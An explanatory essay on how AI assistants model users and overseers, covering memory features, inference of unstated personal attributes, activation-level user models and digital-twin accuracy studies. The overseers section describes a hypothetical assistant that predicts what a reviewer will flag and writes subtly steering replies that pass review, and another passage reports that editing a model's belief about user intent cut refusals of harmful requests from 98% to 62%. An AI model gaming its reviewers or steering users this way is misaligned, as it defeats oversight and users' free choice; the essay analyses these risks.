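# Ethical limits on AI systems that model the minds and preferences of users and overseers

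## What it means to model a person

AI systems that serve people work from some picture of them. Recommender systems and tutoring software have done this for decades, mostly by recording what users chose or which exercises they got wrong. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have richer material because people tell them about their jobs, illnesses and quarrels in ordinary sentences. These models can also form a picture of the people who test and supervise them. Whether either kind of modelling has ethical limits depends a good deal on what it means to model a person.

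In an invented case, a woman asks an assistant to help her write a resignation letter. The assistant can recall her saying in the spring that she keeps the books for a dental practice and that her manager shouts. She wants her last day to fall after the 28th, when she is paid, and she has now asked three times for softer wording. From this the assistant can infer that she has little money saved and fears conflict, though she has said neither. It can also predict how she will react to each reply it might give. If it only writes the letter, she will probably send it tonight. If it adds that she could claim payment for unused leave, she will probably put off sending it, because a claim feels to her like a confrontation. If it asks whether she is sure, she may close the window and stay in the job another year.

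A *user model* is the information about a particular user that a system holds or infers and then uses to decide how to respond. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, define a user model by its role in decisions, whatever its format, so it may consist of saved messages, a readable profile or a string of learned numbers. By that definition, information about the shouting manager belongs to the user model only if it changes the reply, for example by making the letter shorter and leaving out her reasons. A note that the system never retrieves, or retrieves and ignores, is just a memory. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) limits the term to the inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction, which would leave out what she stated outright. The wider sense suits an ethical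 inquiry better, since she might object to the use of her own words as much as to a guess. *Personalisation* means changing a system's output according to its user model.

Her low savings and her fear of conflict are *inferred attributes*, properties the system assigns to her although she never mentioned them. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), a study of Reddit comments, concludes that word choice, tone and patterns of reasoning can reveal a writer's background or personality even when the writer doesn't state them. Such inferences can be wrong. Perhaps she picked the 28th because a colleague comes back from leave that day, but the system will still treat her as short of money.

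Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, describe how a language model's reply depends on its estimate of who the user is. They study *implicit user models*, which exist only in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and not as a readable profile. Working with small open models, they found ways to alter this estimate directly. In their illustration, changing the inferred income from middle to low shifts travel suggestions towards cheaper options. A bookkeeper with healthy savings could get the cautious advice meant for someone without any, and nothing on her screen would explain why.

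### Predicting behaviour and representing a mind

Suppose the system correctly predicts that the woman will not send her letter tonight. It could rely only on the pattern that people who ask for three softer drafts seldom send the fourth. Or it could have a hypothesis about her state of mind. She may dread her manager's reaction, she may not want to leave at all, or she may mistakenly believe that her contract forbids giving notice before the end of the month. Each hypothesis leads to the same prediction but calls for a different reply. If she dreads the conversation, rehearsing it would help. If she does not want to leave, she does not need a letter. If she is mistaken about the notice period, the system can correct her in one sentence.

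Researchers building systems that respond to people have to deal with the gap between what people do and why they do it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* that someone who picks up a cup may want to drink or to hand it to somebody else. In *Mind Modeling*, Gena (2026) distinguishes conventional user profiling, which correlates behaviour with preferences and traits, from an approach that treats behaviour as evidence for revisable hypotheses about beliefs, goals and emotions. In her example, hesitation could be a sign of uncertainty, anxiety or avoidance.

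Psychologists call the richer ability *theory of mind*, which means attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone and using them to explain or predict behaviour. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the phrase to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have it. The term has become ambiguous when applied to machines. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes testing whether a system gives the answers people give from testing whether it reaches them the way people do.

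In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) took the stricter view that theory of mind is a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by that standard. In one set of stories, a character chose between a nearby box and a basket across the room, given which fruit he liked and what he believed each contained. In the other set, he chose between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. The two sets had the same logical structure, so a system using a general model of minds should have treated them alike. GPT-4o's predictions roughly tracked human-like judgements within each set but correlated only moderately between the sets (r = 0.48). Newer models may well do better, but the test shows how a system can give good answers without a consistent model of a mind.

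A system can also identify a person's mental state correctly and fail to predict what that person will do. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote two-sentence stories in which a character lacks an important fact. In one, a can of crisps has gone mouldy and Mary carries it to the till. They then asked models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the questions about awareness correctly, 64.4% of those about behaviour and 40.0% of those about reasonableness, where guessing would score 50%. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) call recognising a mental state explicit theory of mind, and using it to predict or judge behaviour applied theory of mind. On the same stories, they found that a small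 model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time, and 63.2% when the prompt included a reminder of the character's mental state. So a system might accurately label someone "afraid of conflict" and still misjudge what they will do about it. Whether a system that got both right would *understand* that person is a separate philosophical question.

### What a complete model would be

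A *complete model* is an ideal limit. It would predict a person's behaviour in every domain of life as accurately as the person's own consistency allows, and it would represent the mental states behind that behaviour. No existing system is complete in breadth, accuracy or representation of mental states.

A model that covered everything about the woman's working life would still lack breadth, because it would omit how she votes, how she grieves and what she would forgive her sister. The most ambitious attempts at modelling individuals are *digital twins*, language models that receive data about one real person and have to answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built theirs from two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults and tested them on surveys and experiments. *Synthetic Personalities*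 (2026) calls every such twin a "lossy representation", since no set of inputs fully captures a person. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, adds that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse would judge a copy very differently, and that there is little evidence so far on how a spouse would judge one. His paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the observation is hard to dispute, since someone could answer a questionnaire as you would and still be unable to convince your spouse that they were you.

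People don't always give the same answers to the same questions, so a twin's accuracy is usually compared with *test-retest agreement*, the rate at which people repeat their answers when researchers question them again later. Dividing the twin's accuracy by this rate gives a score relative to the person. If the woman repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks and her twin matches 72% of them, the twin scores 0.9. A score of 1.0 would mean that the twin predicts her as well as her own earlier answers do. Measured twins fall short of that. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports 71.72% accuracy for its twins, against 81.72% for the participants' own earlier answers. However, test-retest agreement counts some reasoned changes of mind as inconsistency. If the woman wants to resign on Monday but wants to stay on Friday after talking with her sister, a twin that keeps giving Monday's answer has missed an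 important change. Brunet suggests that a copy should instead match the range of responses a person might give in different circumstances, which is a better target but much harder to measure.

Mental states quickly become harder to model once people think about one another. The wording of a resignation letter, for example, depends on what the writer thinks her manager will believe about her reasons. Psychologists call this a second-order belief. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing tests of such reasoning contain shortcuts. If everyone in a story sees the cake move, for instance, one fact answers every question about who thinks what. In the paper's own questions, each layer of belief depends on a different event. Four recent language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions, 44.6%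 on second-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order questions.

Those figures come from direct prompting. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-6 Sol scored 42% on fourth-order questions about narratives. It scored 76% when it wrote down who saw what and an ordinary program did the lookup. People also did badly, scoring about 9% on fourth- and fifth-order questions combined, but they could not reread the stories. The results are therefore evidence against completeness, but little evidence that machines are worse or better at this than people.

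The ideal is still worth defining because some objections to modelling people apply only to a system that could foresee nearly everything a person will do, while others apply to much less accurate ones. In the resignation letter example, a system that had two facts about the woman right and the rest of her life wrong could still affect whether she leaves her job.

### Users and overseers

The woman is a *user*, someone the system serves and may influence. An *overseer* is anyone who directs, evaluates, audits or can correct an AI system, such as a developer, a rater who scores its answers, an operator who deploys it or a public official. Suppose a reviewer at the company behind the assistant reads a sample of conversations and flags replies that pressure users about personal decisions. His verdicts are useful because they depend on his own judgement of what he reads.

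Suppose a reviewer checks whether an AI assistant leaves users free to decide about quitting their jobs, and the assistant can predict what he will flag. He flags the blunt question "are you sure?" but passes a sympathetic paragraph about how hard it is to find work, even though the paragraph keeps more people in their jobs. An assistant that optimises for his approval will write the paragraph. His approval is then evidence only that the assistant predicted him well, and no longer that it leaves users free to decide. The assistant can do this without anything close to a complete model of him, because it only needs to predict what he will flag.

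The two roles also differ in who may be wronged. If the assistant steers the woman, any wrong is mainly to her, and she might reasonably agree to some steering in exchange for better help. But other people rely on the reviewer's judgement, so they still have a complaint even if he is happy for the system to model him.

Systems may need to model overseers as well as users. An operator who writes "keep it brief" depends on the system to work out what he means by brief. The roles also overlap. A user who types "stop asking about my savings" is correcting the system, and to that extent overseeing it. The overseer's case differs because people need his judgement to remain independent of the system he is judging.

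### Inferring, storing, predicting and acting

"Modelling" covers four acts that a system can perform, and people can judge, separately. The system *infers* when it concludes from the date of the 28th that the woman is short of money. It *stores* when it keeps that conclusion, or anything she said, for later. It *predicts* when it estimates that mentioning unused leave would make her delay the letter. It *acts on the prediction* when it omits the leave for that reason.

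An objection to one of these need not apply to the others. She might mind the inference because she had chosen not to discuss her finances, even if the system forgot it a second later. A stored note reading "low savings, avoids conflict" does little harm on the evening of the letter but could do a great deal if her employer got hold of it during a dispute about her final pay. Deleting the note would deal with that risk, but the system could still draw the same inference from her next message. The system also need not act on a prediction. The assistant could estimate that "are you sure?" would stop her and still write the letter she asked for.

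When the assistant acts on its prediction, she can lose something without knowing it. If it drops the sentence about unused leave because it predicts she would object, she may forgo money she never learned she could claim. The assistant could also use the same prediction to be considerate, for example by finishing the letter first and then explaining that she can raise the leave claim by email. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats adapting one's behaviour in response to predictions about others as a separate ability, called functional theory of mind.

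Gena's main example shows how an intimate inference can lead to a mild action. A care robot notices that an elderly man hesitates slightly and does not mention his medication. It considers several hypotheses (he believes he has taken it, he has forgotten, he is avoiding the subject) and assigns a degree of confidence to each. Then it tentatively asks him whether he has already taken it. The robot has made inferences about his memory and health, but its question leaves the answer to him. A trivial inference can also be put to harmful use. For example, a system could use the woman's preference for short messages to hide half her options. Gena warns of over-interpretation and of systems that influence people by acting on uncertain guesses, and both dangers are present with today's partial models.

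A case for limits therefore has to start from what these models can do, because a rule against perfect prediction would not affect today's assistants. The next step is to identify what, if anything, is wrong with modelling someone, and which of the four acts involves that wrong. The last is to work out what limits follow, and whether the woman writing her letter and the reviewer reading it afterwards need the same ones.

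## How an AI system forms a model of its user

Most of the assistant's information about the bookkeeper comes from remarks she made for other reasons. She brought up her shouting manager in the spring while asking for help with an email, and she mentioned payday to explain a date. To turn such remarks into a user model, the system has to collect them, infer attributes from them, represent the result in some form and use it in its next reply. The form matters to her because she can read and correct a profile in plain English, but not a string of numbers inside a language model.

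### What assistants collect

A chat assistant can learn a good deal about its user from conversation alone, but by late 2026 the large ones could draw on much more. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets subscribers connect the Gemini assistant to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Google Photos, YouTube history and saved activity from Search, Maps and Shopping. Users who want Gemini to use their photos must first turn on face grouping and tell Google which face is theirs.

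These sources record behaviour as well as statements. If the bookkeeper had connected her search history, the assistant could have seen her looking up notice periods a month before she mentioned a letter. An inbox also contains other people's words. Google advertises insights about the user's relationships and the people around her, so the model could include her sister and her manager even if they had never opened the app.

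### Profiles written in words

Some systems store their conclusions about the user in ordinary language. When the user returns, software picks out the lines that seem relevant and gives them to the language model with her new message. The model then processes those lines much as it processes the message.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory feature appeared in April 2024 and at first saved a memory only on a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that reads the chat history and writes memories without the user requesting them. In June 2026 it rebuilt the feature around that process, which now also revises old entries. After the trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

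According to Anthropic's August 2026 product announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude stopped summarising conversations after they ended and began saving short topic files while the user is still talking. Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing over longer tasks, reads and adds to the same files. Google's Gemini builds its profile of the user from past chats. According to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*, Google began letting users open this profile in November 2026 as an editable list, sorted into categories such as career and interests. Officially, the list was for paying adults in the US, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported that it also worked on a free account abroad.

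OpenAI's announcement includes pairs of replies that show what such a profile does. In one pair, a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash metering for an underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two strobes, recommends one trigger and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both strobes. Another pair shows how an outdated profile can lead to an unsuitable answer. A user back home in California asks for takeaway food and gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore.

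Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's scores for the memory upgrade. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. Although OpenAI designed the tests itself, the newer system still failed more than a quarter of those on preferences.

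A readable profile also shows only part of the user model. OpenAI states that its memory summary may leave things out, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring a subject up less often but does not delete the chat or email it came from. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. The same is true of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and users have to delete the memory separately. Switching off Gemini's memory stops it from adding new facts but leaves the old ones in place.

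The companies also differ in what they allow into the profile. Claude does not store information about topics such as health, race, religion or politics unless users opt in. It never saves some details, such as government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even on request. These rules limit only what Claude stores, so it could still infer the bookkeeper's anxiety from her third request for softer wording.

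### Inferring what users leave out

This kind of inference relies on associations that a language model learns in training. Someone who complains about finding childcare for half-term probably has a child at school and lives in Britain, though she has said neither. Research on how well language models do this goes back to *Beyond Memorization* (2023), in which Robin Staab and colleagues showed that the models could infer personal attributes that a writer had never stated.

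*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) measured how much an assistant could infer about a user over long use. The study took 300 profiles from US census microdata, each with 24 attributes, including age, occupation, income, citizenship and disability. Claude Sonnet 5 played each person through 80 sessions of ordinary requests to an assistant, which wrote a summary after every session. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash each served as the assistant. At intervals, the model serving as the assistant read the accumulated summaries and guessed all 24 attributes. The paper defines *leakage* as the share guessed correctly, weighted so that closely related attributes, such as personal and household income, do not count double.

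When the assistant could not consult its summaries during the conversations, leakage after 80 sessions averaged 53.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the same records, reached 58.5%. These figures somewhat overstate how much the models inferred, because some attributes, such as military service, have only two possible values, and a model that always picks the more common one will often be right. Location, by contrast, had 234 possible values.

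The models could answer "undetermined", but without memory they did so for only 5% to 7% of the attributes. Depending on the model, 39% to 47% of their other answers were wrong. A profile built this way would contain many false entries, so objections to acting on such guesses apply to today's partial models of users.

Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight real people, who brought matters from their own lives to an assistant over 30 sessions. The researchers told them not to state any of eight attributes directly. By the end, the system had between three and six of the eight right for each person. For seven participants, the system got at least one attribute right that they did not remember stating.

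### Tracking a state that changes

The bookkeeper's willingness to resign may change by her next message, even though her occupation will not. In *Know You Before You Speak*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes that she has been taking a new medication for two weeks. She may be worried about side effects, pleased with her progress or thinking of stopping. Their system, PUMA, treats the user as having a hidden state that changes during the conversation and that the system can only estimate.

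PUMA uses two models. The *transition model*, p(s_t | s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), gives the probability of each possible user state s_t at turn t, given the user's previous state s_{t-1} and the system's last action a_{t-1}. The *observation model*, p(o_t | s_t), gives the probability that someone in state s_t would say o_t, the user's words at that turn.

In the resignation letter example, using invented numbers, the assistant starts out thinking the woman is equally likely to be ready to resign or undecided. It then offers to help her rehearse the conversation with her manager. Its transition model gives a ready person a 90% chance of still being ready after such an offer, and an undecided person a 20% chance of becoming ready. The assistant averages the two and predicts a 55% chance that she is now ready.

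She replies, "Could you make it a bit softer first?" Under the observation model, the chance of that reply is 20% if she is ready and 60% if she is undecided. The assistant had predicted a 55% chance that she was ready and a 45% chance that she was undecided. Multiplying each prediction by the matching chance gives 0.11 for ready (0.55 × 0.2) and 0.27 for undecided (0.45 × 0.6). Scaled to add up to one, these become 29% and 71%, so the assistant now thinks she is probably undecided.

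PUMA's formal rule selects the belief that stays close to the prediction while making the user's words as unsurprising as possible. If the belief can take any form, this is the calculation above, Bayes' rule. PUMA then compares possible next actions and favours those that should reduce its uncertainty about the user and those likely to produce the responses its designers prefer. The transition model therefore includes an estimate of how each reply would affect the user.

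Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on transcripts of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Annotators had marked each turn with one of three stages: not yet considering change, considering it, or preparing for it. Using Qwen3-8B, a small language model, PUMA identified the current stage 68.9% of the time and predicted the next one 71.7% of the time. Its accuracy on the current stage was only a little better than the 66.7% achieved by giving a model a long prompt. PUMA's predictions improved from 61.3% in the opening turns to 75.7% after the tenth turn.

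The difference was larger when PUMA had to choose what to say. It brought 75.9% of simulated clients to the preparation stage, compared with 52.0% for the best rival method. When the researchers removed its running belief about the client, the figure fell to 62.1%. The probabilities come from prompting a language model, not from measuring how people respond to counsellors, so the equations describe the design better than they describe the user.

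### User models inside the activations

A language model can also adapt to a user without writing anything down. In September 2026 Holmov and colleagues published Belief Self-Distillation, a method for reading and editing the implicit user model they found in three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B).

In one method, researchers first show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, for example whether her income is low, middle or high. They call the probabilities it gives to the options its *belief*, written b. They rotate the options and average the results, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

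Next, in the read step, they run the model on the conversation alone and record its hidden state h, the list of numbers it has computed at one layer by the end of the text. A matrix A compresses h into a vector, v = Ah, with 128 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original length. In the write step, they give a second copy of the model the question about income but not the conversation. A matrix B expands v to full length, and they add the result, Bv, to the second copy's own hidden state. The second copy's answer gives a new set of probabilities, b'.

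Training changes only A and B, not the language model. It minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(b || b'), which measures how far the second copy's probabilities are from the original ones. The second copy is not given the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user must come from the 128 numbers.

The method covers 13 attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight concern how the user behaves and reasons, including emotional state, trust in AI and whether the user's intentions are benign or adversarial. To change an attribute, the researchers calculate the difference between the average vectors for users the model classes as, for example, middle-income and low-income, then add it to the model's activations. On Llama-3.1-8B this flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user. The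 same technique applied to the raw activations flipped 21%, and random vectors flipped 13%.

Changing one attribute on Llama also flipped answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average. The model may link the attributes, so that a poorer user also becomes a less educated one, or the tool may be imprecise. These results don't show which explanation is right. The tool also worked best on Llama. Its advantage over raw activations was 23 percentage points on OLMo and 13 on Qwen, where random vectors alone flipped 27% of the answers.

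The method recovers the model's belief about the user without checking whether it is true. If the model believes the bookkeeper is a man, even a perfectly trained vector will classify her as one. The multiple-choice format may also create some of the beliefs that the method recovers, because a model that had formed no belief about her politics must still spread its probability over the options.

Holmov and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of each vector is specific to the user. The rest encodes a default person, whom all three models describe as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. The models are highly confident only about "benign". The bookkeeper's messages have to shift the model away from this default before it adapts to her.

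Detectors trained on openly stated attributes also often miss what a model infers about its user. They scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what the models inferred from natural conversation. An auditor who tested an assistant with sentences like "I am a woman on a low income" could therefore miss most of what it infers about women who never mention their gender or income.

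Such beliefs also affect whether a model refuses a request. When the researchers shifted Llama's estimate of the user's intent from adversarial to benign, its refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Developers have reason to want some sensitivity to intent, since a nurse and someone planning a poisoning can ask the same question about medication doses. But if the model wrongly takes a user for hostile, it could presumably refuse her requests without her being able to tell that this mistake was the cause.

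### How memory changes what users disclose

So far this section has described information flowing from the user to the system. Kaneko and colleagues designed their simulation to test whether the system's memory also changes what the user says. They ran every simulated person through the same requests twice. The assistant kept summaries both times, but it could read them during the conversations in only one of the runs, the memory condition.

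After 80 sessions, leakage averaged 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without, with a gap of five to eight percentage points for each of the four models. Memory also made the assistant's replies more helpful and more consistent with what the user had said before. Sessions with memory were shorter, so the extra leakage did not come from longer conversations.

In one example from the simulations, a user mentions changing shifts, and the summary records it. In a later session, the assistant assumes in its advice that the user works shifts. The user accepts this and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. When the assistant had memory, 38.1% of its replies stated or assumed something about the user that came only from an earlier session.

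The timing supports this account. Users revealed a specific attribute in about 21% of their opening messages, whether or not the assistant had memory. In later messages, after the assistant had replied, the rate was 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without. The researchers then deleted all the assistant's mentions of some attributes for ten sessions. Later disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as expected from the effect of single replies, so each mention seems to make further mentions more likely.

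A user can't easily get out of this loop. To correct a wrong assumption, the user has to reveal the right answer, and if they let it pass, the error often goes back into the record. Refusing to discuss the subject can backfire too. Among simulated users told not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to talk about it more often than those who had it. After a refusal, the assistant leaned towards guessing that the user was uninsured, which exposed those who were and misdescribed insured users who only wanted privacy.

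The human pilot had a similar result. The researchers switched the assistant's memory on and off in blocks of five sessions, and for all eight participants the system made more of its first correct inferences while memory was on. Participants left 80% of the assistant's assumptions and questions about them uncorrected. Eight people are too few to show how large the effect is. The effect may also depend on the memory's design, because in further simulations the gap was smallest when the assistant retrieved only the relevant parts of its record. ChatGPT, which looks for context only when it seems likely to help, may be closer to that version than to one that reads everything.

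The most effective remedy was to instruct the assistant not to state, assume or ask about the user's attributes unless she raised them. This reduced leakage on Qwen3.8-27B from 56% to 51%, compared with 50% with no memory, and kept most of the gain in quality across the two models tested. Anonymising the user's messages or the stored summaries lost much more of that gain.

However, the instruction limits only what the assistant mentions, not what it infers or acts on. Holmov and colleagues warn that if a model is stopped from voicing its view of the user, it may still act on that view, and the view may be harder to inspect.

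## How accurately AI systems predict individual people

The assistant may predict that the bookkeeper won't send her letter tonight, but usually nobody checks whether such predictions come true. To measure accuracy, researchers use digital twins, because they can ask the twin and the real person the same questions. In one study, twins matched people's answers almost as well as people repeated their own. But in another, giving twins a person's answers to more than 500 questions barely improved accuracy over a short demographic profile. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from how the researchers measured accuracy.

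### Building and scoring a digital twin

Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer to conduct two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, a US study of people's lives and opinions, and added its own follow-up questions. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask which trails they liked. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test and played economic games for real money.

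To build the twins, the researchers put each interview transcript into a language model's prompt. The November 2026 version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, although the interviews date from 2024. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had largely covered, since a twin could find those answers in the transcript, and kept the other 150. Some twins also received the participant's survey answers, except the one they had to predict.

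Two weeks later, the participants answered the survey again, and 79.5% of their answers matched their earlier ones. This test-retest agreement is the benchmark for the twins because people are not fully consistent themselves, but a twin can exceed it. Suppose the bookkeeper gives one answer 80% of the time and another answer the rest of the time, at random. Any two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A twin that always gives her usual answer will be right 80% of the time, so it could beat the benchmark and still be wrong about her one time in five.

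### What an interview adds

Accuracy on the 150 survey questions depended heavily on what information the twin had. The last column shows each result divided by the 79.5% agreement.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
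| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% without any knowledge of the individual, so it makes more sense to judge a score of 92% against that baseline than against zero. The gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points. The best twins covered 13.5 of those points, or about two-thirds, while twins with only demographics covered about one point.

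The 2024 version of the study became known for the claim that its twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves. The newer results replace that figure, and Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy next to test-retest agreement, which makes it easier to see how much of a score comes from easy questions.

The interviews made the twins more individual. For 200 participants, the researchers also ran a generic simulation with no information about the person. Twins given only demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61%. Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%.

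Participants stated only about one in ten of their survey answers outright in the interview. For about four in ten, the interview gave the model some basis for an inference. For instance, if a participant said she was at school full time, the model could infer that she probably had no supervisor at work. The twins were almost as accurate with much less than two hours of material. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered it only to 68.7%, so most of the benefit came from the facts and not from the way people spoke.

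The extra material did not help in the economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner who might not. Participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The twins' error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, a difference that could be due to chance. Whatever material they had, the twins made choices closer to the ones that earn the most money than real people did.

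Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how well they keep to those values when money or reputation is at stake. An AI assistant's conversations with a user could have the same limitation. For example, a bookkeeper may have told her assistant many times that she hates confrontation, but it has not seen what she does when her employer owes her a month's pay.

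Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the later revisions after it was founded.

### Predicting answers to new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited back participants from Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers gave those answers to the participants' digital twins, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They preregistered the studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Participants and their twins answered questions such as whether they would share a particular article on social media or apply for a particular job.

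The main accuracy score measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, relative to the length of the scale. If someone picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629 on average. A language model with no personal data scored 0.734, one with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a twin with the full set of answers scored 0.748. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

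Peng and colleagues also asked, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. Here the full data did help, with an average correlation of 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographics and 0.080 with no personal data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in line with people's. A correlation of 0.2 is still weak, because it means the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences between people.

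Personal data can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. In an illustration from the paper, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics predict 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Twins given full data predict 3 and 5, which are still off by one point each but in the right order. The order might be enough for a company choosing which of the two to target with an advert, but an assistant judging how worried one user is would need the actual rating.

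These twins ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got the best overall results from GPT-4.1 when it was set to answer less randomly. This setup raised the correlation to 0.232.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Richer data may reduce these differences. In the study by Park and colleagues, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographics and 5.2 with interviews and surveys. The groups' consistency in their own answers also differed by 5.2 points.

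### Separating a person from the average

Twins can score well by predicting what most people would say. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) introduces a way to measure how much of a twin's success is specific to the individual. The method starts with the *item mean*, the average answer to a question, and subtracts it from a person's answer to get that person's deviation.

Part of the deviation is stable and recurs when the person answers again. Ahn and colleagues call this the *stable signal*. A more descriptive name is *person-specific signal*, since it sets someone apart from the average person. The rest is noise, which changes from one occasion to the next. The table applies this to the bookkeeper, with invented answers on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 10 (agree).

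| Statement | Average person | Her first answer | Her second answer | Stable deviation | Twin's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I avoid arguments | 5 | 9 | 9 | +4 | 6 |
| I like trying new restaurants | 6 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| I worry about money | 4 | 4 | 6 | +1 | 4 |

Her two answers about arguments are both four points above average, so the whole deviation counts as stable. Her answers about restaurants are one point and three points below average. The example treats the midpoint, −2, as stable and each answer's one-point distance from it as noise. The same method gives a stable deviation of +1 for her answers about money.

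The stable deviations average +1, so she tends to answer a point higher than other people whatever the question. Ahn and colleagues call this the *person signal*. Taking it away leaves +3 for arguments, −3 for restaurants and 0 for money. These remainders are the *person-by-item signal*, the part that shows how she differs from others on a particular question. Any answer is therefore a sum:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

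The twin in the table captures only that she avoids arguments a little more than average. Its answers differ from her first answers by 3, 1 and 0 points, which gives an accuracy of 0.867 on the measure that Peng and colleagues use. Her own second answers differ from her first by 0, 2 and 2 points, which also gives 0.867. The twin therefore reproduces her first answers as accurately as she does, even though it misses most of what is distinctive about her. Guessing the average person's answers would score 0.833.

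With real data, two answers from one person are too few to separate signal from noise. Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions from Twin-2K-500 that about 2,000 people had answered twice, typically four weeks apart, and calculated the correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, this correlation equals the stable share of the variance (how widely the deviations spread). The correlation was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance was stable and 38.8% was noise.

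Of that 61.2%, the person-by-item signal made up 54.8 percentage points and the person signal only 6.4. Most of the lasting differences between people are therefore in how they respond to particular questions. This makes people hard to predict from a general description, since the same person can be cautious with money and reckless on a motorbike.

GPT-4.1-mini, the model behind these twins, recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, and missed the rest because that answer also contained noise.

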